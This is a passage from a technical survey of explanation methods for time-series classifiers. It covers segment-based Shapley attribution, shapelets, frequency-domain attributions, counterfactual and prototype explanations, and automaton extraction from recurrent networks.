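Suppose a complete spike adds 8 to a classifier's score and half a spike adds nothing, while a slow drift elsewhere adds 5. If one segment contains the whole spike, its Shapley value is 8 and it ranks above the drift. If a boundary cuts the spike in two, each half has a Shapley value of 4, and the drift appears to be the most important part of the signal. Occlusion instead counts the split spike twice. Removing either half lowers the score by 8, so each half gets 8, and the attributions add up to 21 although the score is 13.

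Longer segments cut through fewer patterns but make the explanation less precise. Mujkanovic and colleagues show a series in which two rising slopes matter. When the segments are too long, the attributions no longer show this and are misleading. Very short segments create so many possible combinations that the sample of altered series becomes too small and the attributions become noisy. Mujkanovic and colleagues used one segment per five time steps, up to 30 segments, with 1,000 altered series per run. They chose these limits by experiment and leave general rules to future work.

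Other methods use the model to help choose the boundaries. *InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with small equal segments, scores them with integrated gradients and repeatedly merges neighbours when this improves the explanation. Its explanations were more faithful than those of LIME-based segment methods on all 12 datasets and more robust on eight. *Implet* (2025) computes attributions for time steps, then looks for stretches where they are consistently high. This makes the attribution map shorter and easier to read, but the result depends on the original attributions. The two sine waves would contain no meaningful stretch for it to find.

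Menadjiev and colleagues measured how much boundary placement matters in GRAIL, their method for explaining regions of a signal. They trained a network to choose the regions and scored the result by the rank correlation between each region's attribution and the effect of replacing it. On one ECG dataset, the score was 0.34 because some boundaries cut through meaningful regions. Moving each boundary to the nearest clean break in the signal raised the score to 0.73 without retraining.

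### Shapelets

A shapelet is a short shape that helps to distinguish one class from another. It can occur anywhere in a series, which solves the problem of an abnormal beat that appears at second two in one recording and second seven in the next. The usual measure of whether series $X$ contains a shapelet $s$ of length $L$ is the distance to the closest match:

$$d(X,s)=\min_{t}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{L}(x_{t+j-1}-s_j)^2}.$$

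A small distance means the shape is present somewhere in the series. A classifier can use these distances as its inputs, and people can understand the results as long as they recognise the shapes. Shapelet length is also hard to choose. *INSHAPE* (2026) describes artificial data in which the class depends on several peaks and how they relate in time. Short shapelets cannot capture this relationship. Shapelets that span several peaks can give perfect accuracy, but they don't show which parts of the series matter.

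Huang and colleagues use shapelets to explain a classifier that was not built from them. Their method, ShapeX, has three steps:

1. Train a small set of shapelets. Each is a convolutional filter that responds where the series resembles it. The training rewards shapelets that predict the class, closely match a real stretch of the series and differ from one another.
2. Find the segments of a new series. At each time step, ShapeX compares the responses of all the shapelets and assigns to each shapelet the time steps where its share of the total exceeds a threshold.
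3. Use these segments as players and calculate their Shapley values from the original classifier's scores, replacing removed segments with straight lines.

If $I_{t,n}$ is the response of shapelet $n$ at step $t$, its share in step 2 is

$$A_{t,n}=\frac{e^{I_{t,n}}}{\sum_m e^{I_{t,m}}}.$$

The shares add up to 1 at every time step, even where the series resembles none of the shapelets. So with four shapelets, at least one share is always 0.25 or more. A threshold below 0.25 would assign every part of the signal to a segment, including stretches where nothing happens.

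ShapeX learns its shapelets from the class labels in the data, not from the classifier's predictions, so the shapelets show what distinguishes the classes, which may differ from what the classifier uses. The Shapley values partly correct for this, since a shape that the classifier ignores gets a value near zero. But they cannot correct for a missing shape. If the classifier relies on a faint ripple that none of the shapelets match, no segment represents the ripple.

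A user could look for such gaps by keeping all the segments, replacing everything else and comparing the classifier's score on the altered series with its score on the original. A large difference would mean the classifier relies on something outside the segments.

Huang and colleagues used occlusion to measure the accuracy of ShapeX's explanations on the public archive of more than 100 datasets. ShapeX's lead over other methods there is therefore about how the segments affect the classifier, not whether people recognise the shapes. Huang and colleagues also describe the Shapley values as approximate causal effects, which is reasonable in that they change the input and observe the output. But these are effects on the classifier's score, so a high value for a heartbeat shape does not mean that the shape causes the disease. The effects also depend on the straight-line filler.

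### Frequencies, moments and sources

The problem with the sine waves disappears once the units are frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform converts a series into a list of coefficients $z$, one per frequency, each recording the strength and phase of one wave. The inverse transform adds the waves together again:

$$x_t=\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}z_k\,e^{2\pi i kt/T}.$$

The classifier's score is therefore also a function of the coefficients, $f(X)=f(T^{-1}(z))$, where $T^{-1}$ is the inverse transform, so an explainer can attribute the score to $z$ without changing the classifier. The filler is also easier to choose. Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out in *Explanation Space* that time series have no well-defined value for a missing feature. A coefficient of zero, however, means that its wave is absent, except at frequency zero, where the coefficient represents the average level.

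*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) places the inverse transform in front of the network as an additional layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation first gives each time step its relevance $R_t$, as it would without the added layer. Since each measurement is a sum of waves, the rule for sums then divides $R_t$ among them. If wave $k$ contributes $x_t^{(k)}$ to the measurement at step $t$, it receives

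$$R_k=\sum_t\frac{x_t^{(k)}}{x_t}\,R_t.$$

This takes almost no extra computation because the relevance moves back only one more layer. But any errors in the time map carry over to the frequency map. If relevance has faded at the start of a long recording, waves that occur mainly there are assigned too little relevance. The paper applies the method to audio and ECG classifiers and shows that it can expose networks that get the right answer for a bad reason.

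Kechris and colleagues instead apply integrated gradients directly to the coefficients. For real-valued coefficients and a filler $\hat z$, the attribution is

$$(z_k-\hat z_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial (f\circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_k}\bigg|_{\hat z+s(z-\hat z)}ds.$$

They extend the formula to complex numbers, which Fourier coefficients require, and prove that the attributions still add up to the difference between the scores for the series and the filler. The method works with any differentiable transform that has a differentiable inverse.

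One of their examples is a regression network, not a classifier, that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. The sensor also picks up arm movements. In a recording where the estimate was wrong by less than one beat per minute, the map highlighted the heart rate and twice that frequency, as expected for a pulse. In another, where the error was 27 beats per minute, the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. Someone who knows the approximate heart rate could tell from such a map that the network was following the movement.

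Deleting the top 3% of frequency coefficients changed the heart-rate estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time steps. This comparison is biased towards frequencies because a pulse consists mainly of a few waves. Deleting a few coefficients can remove nearly all of the pulse, whereas deleting 3% of the time steps leaves most of every wave intact.

The test on a seizure detector is fairer because it compares units of the same kind. Electrodes on the scalp record a mixture of brain activity, muscle activity and electrical noise. Kechris and colleagues separated this mixture into 19 sources with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals. Deleting the source with the highest attribution changed the detector's seizure probability by 0.177 on average, compared with 0.008 for a random source. In the recording they show,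 the source with the highest attribution contained most of the epileptic activity, and the sources with muscle activity received almost no attribution. However, the method doesn't label the sources, so a specialist has to identify each one.

No transform was best on every dataset. Kechris and colleagues replaced highly ranked features with averages and measured how far the predictions moved. On PAM, a dataset of physical activity, the figure was 0.21 for Fourier coefficients and 1.18 for the cepstrum, which is based on the logarithm of the spectrum. On sensor data from semiconductor production, Fourier coefficients scored higher, at 0.77 compared with 0.24 for the cepstrum. The cepstrum is much less familiar to most readers than frequency, so the units with the best score may be the hardest to understand. Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen transform can produce a clean-looking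 but misleading map.

An ordinary Fourier transform describes the whole recording at once, so it cannot show when a vibration began. Time-frequency methods transform short windows instead. A half-second window locates an event to within half a second but can only separate frequencies at least 2 Hz apart, while a two-second window can separate frequencies 0.5 Hz apart but is less exact about time. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) provides a framework for applying existing removal methods to time-frequency representations. Frehr and colleagues describe two other approaches, FreqRISE and FLEXtime. FreqRISE removes random sets of frequencies or time-frequency cells, but it needs many samples and its maps are often noisy. FLEXtime learns which frequency bands to keep, but gives each band one value for the entire series.

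Wavelets offer another compromise. A single step of the Haar wavelet transform replaces each pair of neighbouring values with a scaled sum and a scaled difference:

$$a=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The sums form a smoother series of half the length, and the differences hold the fine detail. Repeating the step on the sums gives coarser and coarser views. In *MIX*, Tran, Doan and colleagues (2025) explain a classifier using several of these views. They first calculate attributions for overlapping segments in each view, then use the most important segments of the best view to refine the others. Finally, they select the strongest features from all the views and show where these lie in the original series.

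*MIX* includes an artificial example in which noise hid the important features in the original series, but the first set of differences revealed them. The researchers tested the method on 33 combinations of datasets and networks, including bidirectional LSTMs. It was the most faithful method in 24 and the most robust in 27. Showing the result on the time axis suits readers who are used to the original trace, but a highlighted stretch does not show whether the classifier used the slow trend or the fine detail there, unless the display also names the view.

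### Named concepts

Frequency bands mean more to engineers than to most other people. C-SHAP, which Jutte and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses more familiar concepts. As Menadjiev and colleagues describe it, the method breaks a series down into trend, bias (its constant level), scale, variance, and low and high frequencies, then calculates exact Shapley values for these components. The calculation is easy because there are so few components.

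C-SHAP's concepts apply to the whole series and don't show where in it a pattern occurs. A plant operator might find "the upward trend in temperature raised the score" sufficient, but for a cardiologist, "high frequencies raised the score" could refer to a notch in one heartbeat, the sharp edges of every beat or electrical interference. C-SHAP also replaces removed components with average values, so the altered series may not look like real ones.

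GRAIL combines named features with positions. Its units are regions such as the P-wave, QRS complex and T-wave of a heartbeat, and each region has features that a person can read. With the general set of features, these are:

- **Level:** the average value in the region.
- **Trend:** the slope of a straight line through it.
- **Scale:** how much the values vary around the line and the peak.
- **Peak:** the height and position of the largest departure from the line.

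A set of clinical features for ECGs uses terms that a cardiologist already knows, such as the height of the main spike and the width of the QRS complex.

To score a group of features, Menadjiev and colleagues keep those features at their observed values and draw values for the other features from reference recordings, which by default are the normal ones. For each region, a generator then draws a new curve that matches all these feature values and joins up with the signal on either side. The default generator is a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth random curves. The group's score, $v(S)$, is the classifier's output averaged over many such curves and measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the class.

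If a QRS complex is too tall, GRAIL replaces its height with one from a normal beat, and the attribution shows how much the departure from normal matters. Generators that fill a gap using the rest of the recording may instead put the abnormal pattern back. Users can choose another reference group, such as patients with a different disease. In tests on ECGs, five choices of reference gave almost the same measured accuracy, so the choice mainly affects which question the explanation answers.

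The generated signals may be unrealistic as a whole because, by default, GRAIL draws missing features independently of the ones it keeps. For example, thickened heart muscle might produce both a tall QRS complex and an altered T-wave, but GRAIL may combine the tall complex with a normal T-wave that no such patient has.

GRAIL divides the score using Owen values, a form of Shapley values for players that belong to groups. Owen values average only over orders in which each region's features join consecutively, so the attributions for the height, width and other features of the QRS complex add up to the Shapley value the complex would have as a single player. A cardiologist can first see which wave mattered and then which of its features did.

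In one test, Menadjiev and colleagues explained the classification of 40 heartbeats that started too early in the ventricles. Cardiologists recognise these beats by their abnormal QRS complex. The complex had the highest attribution in 31 of the 40, averaging 5.07 log-odds. The background between the waves came second at 3.42, but this was the sum of six separate stretches, none above 0.89.

### Age and sex on the same scale

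Medical classifiers often use facts about the patient as well as a signal such as an ECG. A saliency map over the ECG leaves these facts out, even if they determine the prediction. In GRAIL, age and sex can be players alongside the regions, so their attributions are in the same units as those of the regions.

Menadjiev and colleagues tried this with a network that detects left-ventricular hypertrophy. Over 40 recordings, the average attribution size was 1.66 for age, 1.43 for the QRS complex, 0.45 for the T-wave and 0.24 for sex. Age ranked above every part of the ECG in 62.5% of cases. A cardiologist would want to know this, because the diagnosis depends mainly on the voltage of the QRS complex. An explanation of the signal alone would have ranked the QRS complex first in some recordings where age mattered more.

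A simpler check supports the result for age. Changing only the patient's age to the reference group's median moved the log-odds by 1.15 on average, and GRAIL's average attribution for age, counting positive and negative values, was 1.27. In another test, on artificial data with three added variables, GRAIL assigned 0.50 to a variable that was a shortcut to the right answer, 0.39 to a useful one, and a value indistinguishable from zero (0.06) to an irrelevant one.

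The method can also compare ECG leads. For hypertrophy, lead V1 received 40% of the credit, lead I 37% and lead II 24%. This fits a standard voltage criterion that uses V1 but not lead II. Using three leads instead of one increased the time for each explanation from 2.4 to 94 seconds. Menadjiev and colleagues therefore also trained a network that estimates the attributions in a fraction of a second, though somewhat less accurately.

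### What the residual shows

GRAIL's residual is the part of the score that the named features do not reproduce. For each region, Menadjiev and colleagues add an item that restores what those features leave out, so the overall residual is zero for every series and every classifier.

A residual of zero therefore does not measure how well the readable features describe the model. In one worked example, GRAIL's automatically written summary includes the phrase "0% of the decision is unexplained". This is true only arithmetically, because credit that belongs to no named feature has moved to the added items. Readers therefore need to know how large those items are.

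An explanation can leave most of the credit without a description. On FordA, a dataset of engine-sensor recordings, only 18% of the credit went to named features with the default generator, and the other 82% had only a location. An engineer would learn which stretch of the signal mattered, much as with a saliency map, but little about what the classifier responded to there.

This share also depends on the generator. The named features received about half the credit on FordA with a generator that draws rougher curves, although the classifier and recordings were the same. The default generator draws curves that are too smooth for an engine signal, so more of the fine detail ends up in the added items. A small share for the named features can therefore mean that the classifier uses something the features don't describe, or that the generator fits the signal poorly.

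Trying a different generator helps tell these apart. If the named features receive little credit with several generators, the list of features is probably too short. Where the unexplained credit falls may suggest what is missing. If it lies mainly in the QRS complex, a cardiologist could look for a notch there. If it is spread over the whole beat, including the flat stretches between waves, it might come from a ripple from the recording device.

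## Prototypes and counterfactuals

Prototypes and counterfactuals explain a classification by showing another whole series for comparison. For an ECG that a network classifies as abnormal, a prototype would be a typical abnormal recording, probably from another patient, and it could also help explain many other abnormal ECGs. A counterfactual would be the patient's own recording with just enough changed for the network to classify it as normal.

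Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020) note in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* that prototypes give a general picture of a class but don't show which parts of a series set it apart. A counterfactual shows a change that matters, but only for one recording and one alternative class.

### Adversarial examples and advice

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The search for a counterfactual also looks for a small change that flips the label, so *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats the two as formally equivalent. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent and derive limits on how much their results can differ.

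Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ by definition, because the model must be wrong about an adversarial example but can be right about a counterfactual. A classifier that never makes a mistake would have counterfactuals, because for any series there is always a nearest one that it puts in another class, but no adversarial examples.

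Adding a faint ripple to an abnormal heartbeat might make a network classify it as normal. A cardiologist would still see an abnormal beat, so the altered series would be an adversarial example. If the change instead narrowed the main spike to a normal width, the cardiologist might agree with the new label, in which case the series would be only a counterfactual. Telling the two cases apart requires a judgement from outside the model about whether the new label is correct. For some artificial series nobody can make that judgement, and Freiesleben accepts that not every input has a true label.

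The ripple is useless to the cardiologist, but a developer would want to know that such a small disturbance can change the network's diagnosis. Methods that accept only realistic counterfactuals may hide this weakness.

A counterfactual also differs from advice on how to act, which researchers call recourse. It changes the measurements, whereas a patient can only try to change what produces them. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, give the example of telling a patient that 1,000 more steps a day would bring their glucose readings into a normal pattern. This is good advice only if walking has that effect and the patient can walk more. The classifier's response to an altered glucose curve is not evidence of either. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), the distinction has blurred because newer methods consider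 whether a person could make the change. Schlegel and Seidl find that time-series methods rarely account for a user's own constraints.

### The search as a constrained problem

Delaney and colleagues want counterfactuals to be close to the original series, to change a single connected stretch, and to look like real data. They also want a method to offer several different counterfactuals for the same series. For a single counterfactual $X'$ with target class $c'$, the requirements can take this form:

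$$\min_{X'} \lVert X'-X\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
f_{c'}(X')>f_k(X') \text{ for every other class } k\\
s(X,X')\le m\\
u(X')\le\tau
\end{cases}$$

The expression on the left adds up the sizes of all the changes. The first condition requires the classifier to choose the target class. The function $s$ counts the separate stretches that have changed, and $u$ measures how much the new series differs from the real data. The user sets the limits $m$ and $\tau$.

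A heartbeat shows why the last condition is necessary. Suppose that either of these two changes would flip the label:

| Change to the heartbeat | Total change | Stretches changed | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one sample by 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Raise six neighbouring samples by 0.3 each, widening the main spike | 1.8 | 1 | 0.3 |

Each change affects a single stretch, and the one-sample spike is the smaller change in total, so a search without the last condition would choose it. But at 100 samples per second the spike lasts a hundredth of a second, and heart muscle does not produce such a brief jump. The cardiologist would take it for a recording fault and learn nothing about the beat.

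This happens in practice. A widely used optimisation method, which Wachter and colleagues published in 2017, minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f_{c'}(X')-1\bigr)^2+d(X,X').$$

The first term pushes the score for the target class towards 1, the second keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ balances them. The formula has no term that favours realistic results. When Delaney and colleagues applied it to ECG200, a public set of single heartbeats, it produced erratic spikes.

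*Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification* (Kan, Rezaei and Liu, 2024) shows a similar case from GunPoint, which records the position of an actor's hand as the actor draws a gun or points a finger. The method added a zigzag of two visible points to the falling edge of the curve, and the training data contained nothing like it. It had also changed the other values in the 150-point series, but most of those changes were too small to see. If the two visible points alone would not flip the label, the plot misleads the reader. Kan and colleagues therefore count only changes larger than 0.25% of the series' range, and test separately whether the label still flips without the smaller ones.

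### Native Guide

Native Guide, the method of Delaney and colleagues, starts from a real series of another class:

1. Find the training series closest to $X$ among those that the classifier puts in another class. This is the nearest unlike neighbour.
2. Find the neighbour's most influential segment. For a convolutional network, class activation mapping supplies the weights, and the method picks the short stretch where they are largest.
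3. Copy that segment into $X$ at the same time steps.
4. Run the classifier. If the label has not changed, widen the segment and repeat the copy.

Suppose a network gives a normal heartbeat a score of 0.92 for "normal", and the only other class is "heart attack". Copying five time steps from the nearest "heart attack" neighbour lowers the score to 0.80, copying ten lowers it to 0.61, and copying 15 lowers it to 0.45, which flips the label and ends the search. If no shorter segment is enough, Native Guide copies the entire neighbour, so it always finds a counterfactual as long as the training data contain a series of another class. Starting from the second-nearest neighbour gives a different counterfactual for the same heartbeat.

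Delaney and colleagues compared Native Guide with Wachter's method on five datasets, using four automatic detectors of unusual series. Native Guide produced fewer unusual series in 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. These are the shares of counterfactuals for ECG200 that each detector judged to be unlike the training data:

| Detector | Wachter's method | Native Guide |
|---|---|---|
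| Isolation forest | 28% | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 22% | 2% |
| One-class support vector machine | 50% | 16% |
| The same, on a measure of repeated patterns | 44% | 13% |

Native Guide has the lower rate in every row, but its rate ranges from 2% to 26%, so whether a counterfactual counts as plausible depends heavily on the detector. Delaney and colleagues recommend testing with experts as well.

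As with matched surrogates, copying real values does not guarantee a realistic result, because the copied values may not fit the values around them. The risk is smaller for ECG200 than for a ten-second ECG, because each ECG200 series contains one heartbeat and the waves roughly line up.

The copied segment can also contain more changes than are needed to alter the classification. Freiesleben points out that if a counterfactual is not the closest one possible, readers may mistake an irrelevant difference for a cause. For example, when the neighbour's spike is wider and taller, Native Guide copies both properties, even if the network responds only to width.

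An ordinary LSTM lacks the averaging layer that class activation mapping requires. Delaney and colleagues suggest SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, as another source of weights. Poor weights do less harm in Native Guide than in a saliency map. If the weights are wrongly high for late time steps, Native Guide starts in the wrong place and may copy a longer segment than necessary, but it still checks that the classifier's prediction has changed.

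### Saliency maps, evolution and shapelets

Some successors learn the weights as part of the search. *Info-CELS* (2024) and its multivariate relative *M-CELS* (2024) learn a new saliency map for each series and use it to decide which values to replace with the neighbour's. *M-CELS* penalises maps that mark many time steps or change abruptly between adjacent ones, much as Dynamask does. However, Dynamask's replacement values are meant to carry no information, while the neighbour's carry evidence for another class. With more than two classes, *Info-CELS* and *M-CELS* aim for the class with the second-highest probability.

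TSEvo finds counterfactuals with an evolutionary search instead of a formula-driven one. It creates a population of altered series, mutates and recombines them, and keeps those that best combine the desired class with a small overall change and few changed values. The user gets several counterfactuals to choose from, but the search has to run the classifier many times.

SETS first collects shapelets that occur in only one class. It then overwrites those of the original class and inserts those of the target class until the predicted label changes. The result should be easy to describe, for example as "a dip appeared after the peak". But SETS finds no counterfactual if it runs out of shapelets, and it has to rescale each one to fit its new position. In the GunPoint example, poor scaling left a gap in the curve that did not occur in any training series.

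### Several channels

When a time series has several channels, a counterfactual method also has to select which ones to change. CoMTE replaces whole channels with those of the nearest unlike neighbour. An engineer could learn from this that the vibration sensor made the difference, but not when. SETS tries one channel first and then combinations of channels. The number of possible combinations doubles with each additional channel.

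*Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, 2025) extends Native Guide to multivariate series with a method called CONFETTI. CONFETTI copies a segment across all channels and widens it until the target class reaches a chosen probability. An evolutionary search then selects which copied values to keep and which to restore to the original. The search balances a confident prediction, few changed values and a small total change.

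On seven datasets and two convolutional networks, every CONFETTI counterfactual changed the predicted class. CoMTE succeeded in 91% to 93% of cases, TSEvo in about 80% and SETS in about 77%. CONFETTI left 81% to 88% of the values unchanged, compared with about 55% for CoMTE and 1% for TSEvo.

The figure for TSEvo reflects a strict count, in which Paredes Cetina and colleagues include every changed value, however small the change. Kan and colleagues ignore invisible changes, and by their count TSEvo was among the better methods. The stricter count favors CONFETTI, which either copies a value or leaves it exactly as it was. CONFETTI's plausibility is also uncertain. Choosing value by value could produce a jagged mixture of two series, and the plausibility score was 0.99 for every method in the comparison, so it can't be used to rank them.

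Without class activation weights, CONFETTI's counterfactuals were still valid, but their average total change rose from 107 to 145 for one network and from 111 to 168 for the other. This supports the view that poor weights make a counterfactual's changes larger without making it invalid.

### The 2024 benchmark and the 2026 review

Before 2024, researchers tested most new methods on five to ten datasets and a single classifier. Kan and colleagues compared six methods on 20 univariate and 10 multivariate datasets with three classifiers: two convolutional networks and a simple network without convolution. None was recurrent, so the results may not hold for LSTMs.

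| Method | What it changes | Did well on | Did poorly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbour | The whole series | Validity, plausibility, speed | Total change |
| Native Guide | One segment | Validity, few segments, plausibility, speed | Univariate series only; needs access to the network |
| CoMTE | Whole channels | Validity, few segments, plausibility | Total change |
| SETS | Shapelets | Few segments on multivariate data | Validity; many channels |
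| Wachter's method | Any value | Total change, few visible changes | Few segments, plausibility, long series |
| TSEvo | Any value | Validity, few visible changes | Few segments, plausibility, speed |

No method was best on every measure. The nearest unlike neighbour was the most plausible, as expected, because it is a real series, but it often differs too much from the original to show what mattered. Wachter's method made the smallest changes but took so long that Kan and colleagues left it out of the multivariate comparison. They recommend Native Guide for univariate series if the network's weights are available, and CoMTE as an option for multivariate series. They suggest that Wachter's method and TSEvo could help find misleading features that a classifier has learned, which fits the developer's interest in the faint ripple.

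Their measure of plausibility compares series by their representations in the classifier's last layer, not by their shape. This is a weakness because an adversarial series may have a representation close to those of real members of the target class, and so score well even though a cardiologist would find it implausible.

Two years later, Schlegel and Seidl reviewed 26 methods. Many of the newer ones are designed to make changes that are both small and realistic. Sub-SpaCE and Multi-SpaCE use evolutionary search and restrict the changes to a few continuous stretches of the series. Others, such as GLACIER, can convert a series into a short list of numbers, change those numbers and convert them back. The network that converts them back has learned to rebuild real series, so its output tends to be realistic, but people can rarely tell what a change in those numbers means.

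Schlegel and Seidl report that some evolutionary methods changed as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained optimisation could change more than 70% of the time points by very small amounts. They have put most of the methods into one software library, which makes it easier to test them under the same conditions. They rated the families of methods partly on their own judgement, and found no method that dominates. Few methods preserve long trends or seasonal patterns, and most do not ensure that related channels change together. Research has concentrated more on algorithms than on people, although a study in Bergen has examined how people use prototypes and counterfactuals.

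### Prototypes picked by clustering

A simple way to find prototypes after training is to sort the series of a class into clusters and show one real series from each. The usual choice is the medoid, the series with the smallest total distance to the others in its cluster $C$:

$$\arg\min_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in C}d(X_i,X_j).$$

An average would often be misleading as a prototype. If two recordings each have a spike of height 1 but at different moments, their average has two spikes of height 0.5, which neither recording contains. A medoid avoids this problem because it is always a real recording. Several clusters are useful when a class contains different kinds of series, as "abnormal ECG" does.

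The distance $d$ determines what the prototypes explain. If $d$ is computed from the measurements and the clusters follow the true labels, the prototypes describe only the data. To describe the classifier, a researcher can group the series by predicted class and measure distances between the network's internal outputs. Series with similar internal outputs then fall into the same cluster even if they look different, and the reader still has to find out what they have in common.

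### Pictures as prototypes

A prototype helps only readers who can interpret the trace. *PIP* (Ghods and Cook, 2022) replaces the trace with a picture. Before training, users sketch one picture for each class, such as a figure climbing stairs, so nurses and engineers can choose different pictures for the same data.

PIP then trains a network with these parts:

- **Encoder:** turns a series into a list of numbers.
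- **Prototypes:** lists of the same length, which the network learns. It compares the encoded series with each prototype and classifies the series from the resulting similarity scores.
- **Generator:** turns an encoded series into the picture for its class. After training, it can also draw the prototypes.

Training also encourages prototypes to lie close to real series, and series to lie close to a prototype. A prototype on the border between "walking" and "walking upstairs" may look like a mix of the two, which shows that the network has trouble separating these classes.

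PIP is not post-hoc, because its prototypes are part of the classifier. Replacing an existing network with PIP would usually cost accuracy:

| Test error | PIP | ResNet (convolutional network) | ROCKET (random convolutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity | 10.2% | 4.4% | 10.7% |
| Engine faults (FordA) | 15.5% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Spoken Arabic digits | 4.7% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

Ghods and Cook asked 35 people, including ten clinicians, to predict a model's output from its explanation. Participants were right 90% of the time with PIP's pictures, 79% with a decision tree and 35% with prototypes that had not been turned into pictures. They took 12 seconds on average with the pictures, 58 with the tree and 36 with the other prototypes.

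The task made the pictures look more informative than they are. Each picture had a similarity score above it, so participants could pick the one with the best score and name its class. This shows that people recognised the pictures, which Ghods and Cook drew for the study, but not that they understood what in the accelerometer signal led to "walking upstairs". Written class names with the same scores might have worked as well, but the study did not include them.

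Twenty-four participants chose PIP as the most interpretable model, and 11 chose the decision tree. Clinicians valued PIP's pictures for quick decisions in emergencies. Ten of the 11 who preferred the tree had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and Ghods and Cook report that this group liked being able to follow the decision and fix the model or the data.

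## Rules, automata and written explanations

The decision tree that some participants preferred to PIP's pictures is a symbolic explanation, which describes a classifier using symbols with fixed meanings and explicit rules for combining them. The rule "If the temperature rises twice, the classifier predicts a failure" is another example. Symbolic explanations can also be stricter, like automata and logical formulas, or looser, like ordinary sentences.

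### From measurements to symbols

Sensors produce numbers, so someone first has to decide which numbers count as "rise", "flat" or "above threshold". This step is called symbolisation. Suppose a classifier calls one machine faulty and another healthy after six vibration readings from each:

- **Faulty:** 2.0, 2.3, 3.1, 3.2, 4.6, 4.5
- **Healthy:** 2.0, 2.3, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.2

In the table, an arrow marks an increase larger than the threshold, and a dash marks any other change.

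| Threshold | Faulty machine | Healthy machine | A rule for "faulty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ↑ ↑ – ↑ – | ↑ ↑ – – – | At least three rises |
| 0.5 | – ↑ – ↑ – | – ↑ – – – | At least two rises |
| 1.0 | – – – ↑ – | – – – – – | At least one rise |
| 2.0 | – – – – – | – – – – – | None, because the machines look the same |

The first three rules all fit both machines. A third machine, with readings of 2.0, 2.6, 2.7, 3.4, 3.4 and 3.4, is faulty under the "two rises" rule but not under the other two. To find out which rule describes the classifier, a researcher has to run it on more series like this one. Thresholds on the level cause the same difficulty. "Above 4" separates the first two machines, but "above 3" does not, because both stay above 3 from the third reading on.

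*Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) describes two earlier methods that depend on such choices. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio detected trends and extreme values, clustered them and used decision trees to derive rules from the clusters. Veerappa, Anneken and Burkart extracted rules from a neural network for maritime data and examined how the rules' quality depends on how they binned the values.

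### Extracting an automaton

A finite automaton processes symbols one at a time and is always in one of a limited number of states. The rule "at least two rises" needs three states: no rise so far, one rise, and two or more. Each rise moves the automaton to the next state, and a flat step leaves it where it is. It outputs "faulty" if it finishes in the third state. A recurrent network also updates a state with every input, but a person can draw the automaton on paper.

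*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, a learning algorithm from 1987, to obtain an automaton from a trained network. L\* needs a teacher to answer two kinds of query, and here the network is the teacher. For a membership query, the teacher gives the class of one string of symbols. For an equivalence query, it determines whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all strings and, if not, gives a counterexample.

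Suppose the network has learned the rule "at least two rises":

1. The network classifies the empty string, a single rise and a single flat step as healthy. The algorithm proposes an automaton with one state, whose output is always "healthy".
2. The equivalence query returns a counterexample: the network classifies two rises as faulty.
3. The algorithm now uses "add one rise" as a test. After no rises, the added rise leaves the class at "healthy", but after one rise it changes the class to "faulty". These two situations therefore need separate states. Two rises are already faulty, so they need a third.
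4. The algorithm proposes the automaton with three states. It has no counterexamples, so the search ends.

Membership queries only require running the network, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer to an equivalence query with a coarse map of the network's hidden states, which starts as a single region. They trace the same strings through the map and the proposed automaton. If two strings end in the same region of the map but in different states of the automaton, some continuation must lead the automaton to classify them differently. They add this continuation to both strings and run the network. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either string, they have a counterexample. Otherwise, the region is too coarse, and they split it.

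Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement, but the network may differ from the map and the automaton even when those two agree.

The method works well when the network has learned a simple language. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on seven standard test languages whose automata have at most five states, and recovered the correct automaton for each in under two seconds. For gated recurrent networks trained on random ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols.

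One LSTM recognised simple e-mail addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction algorithm found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After almost three minutes, the algorithm proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to guessing, and then ran out of time while refining it. A developer would learn that the network was faulty, but would not get a readable description of what it had learned.

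Weiss and colleagues did not test sensor data, which would add two difficulties. First, a symbol such as "rise" covers many different numbers. To answer a membership query, a researcher has to turn the symbols back into measurements, and the network may classify a rise of 0.6 differently from a rise of 1.4. The automaton then describes the network only for the values the researcher picked. Second, if each of an ECG's twelve leads can rise, fall or stay flat, there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible symbols for every time step, and L\* has to test each of them in every state.

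### Temporal logic

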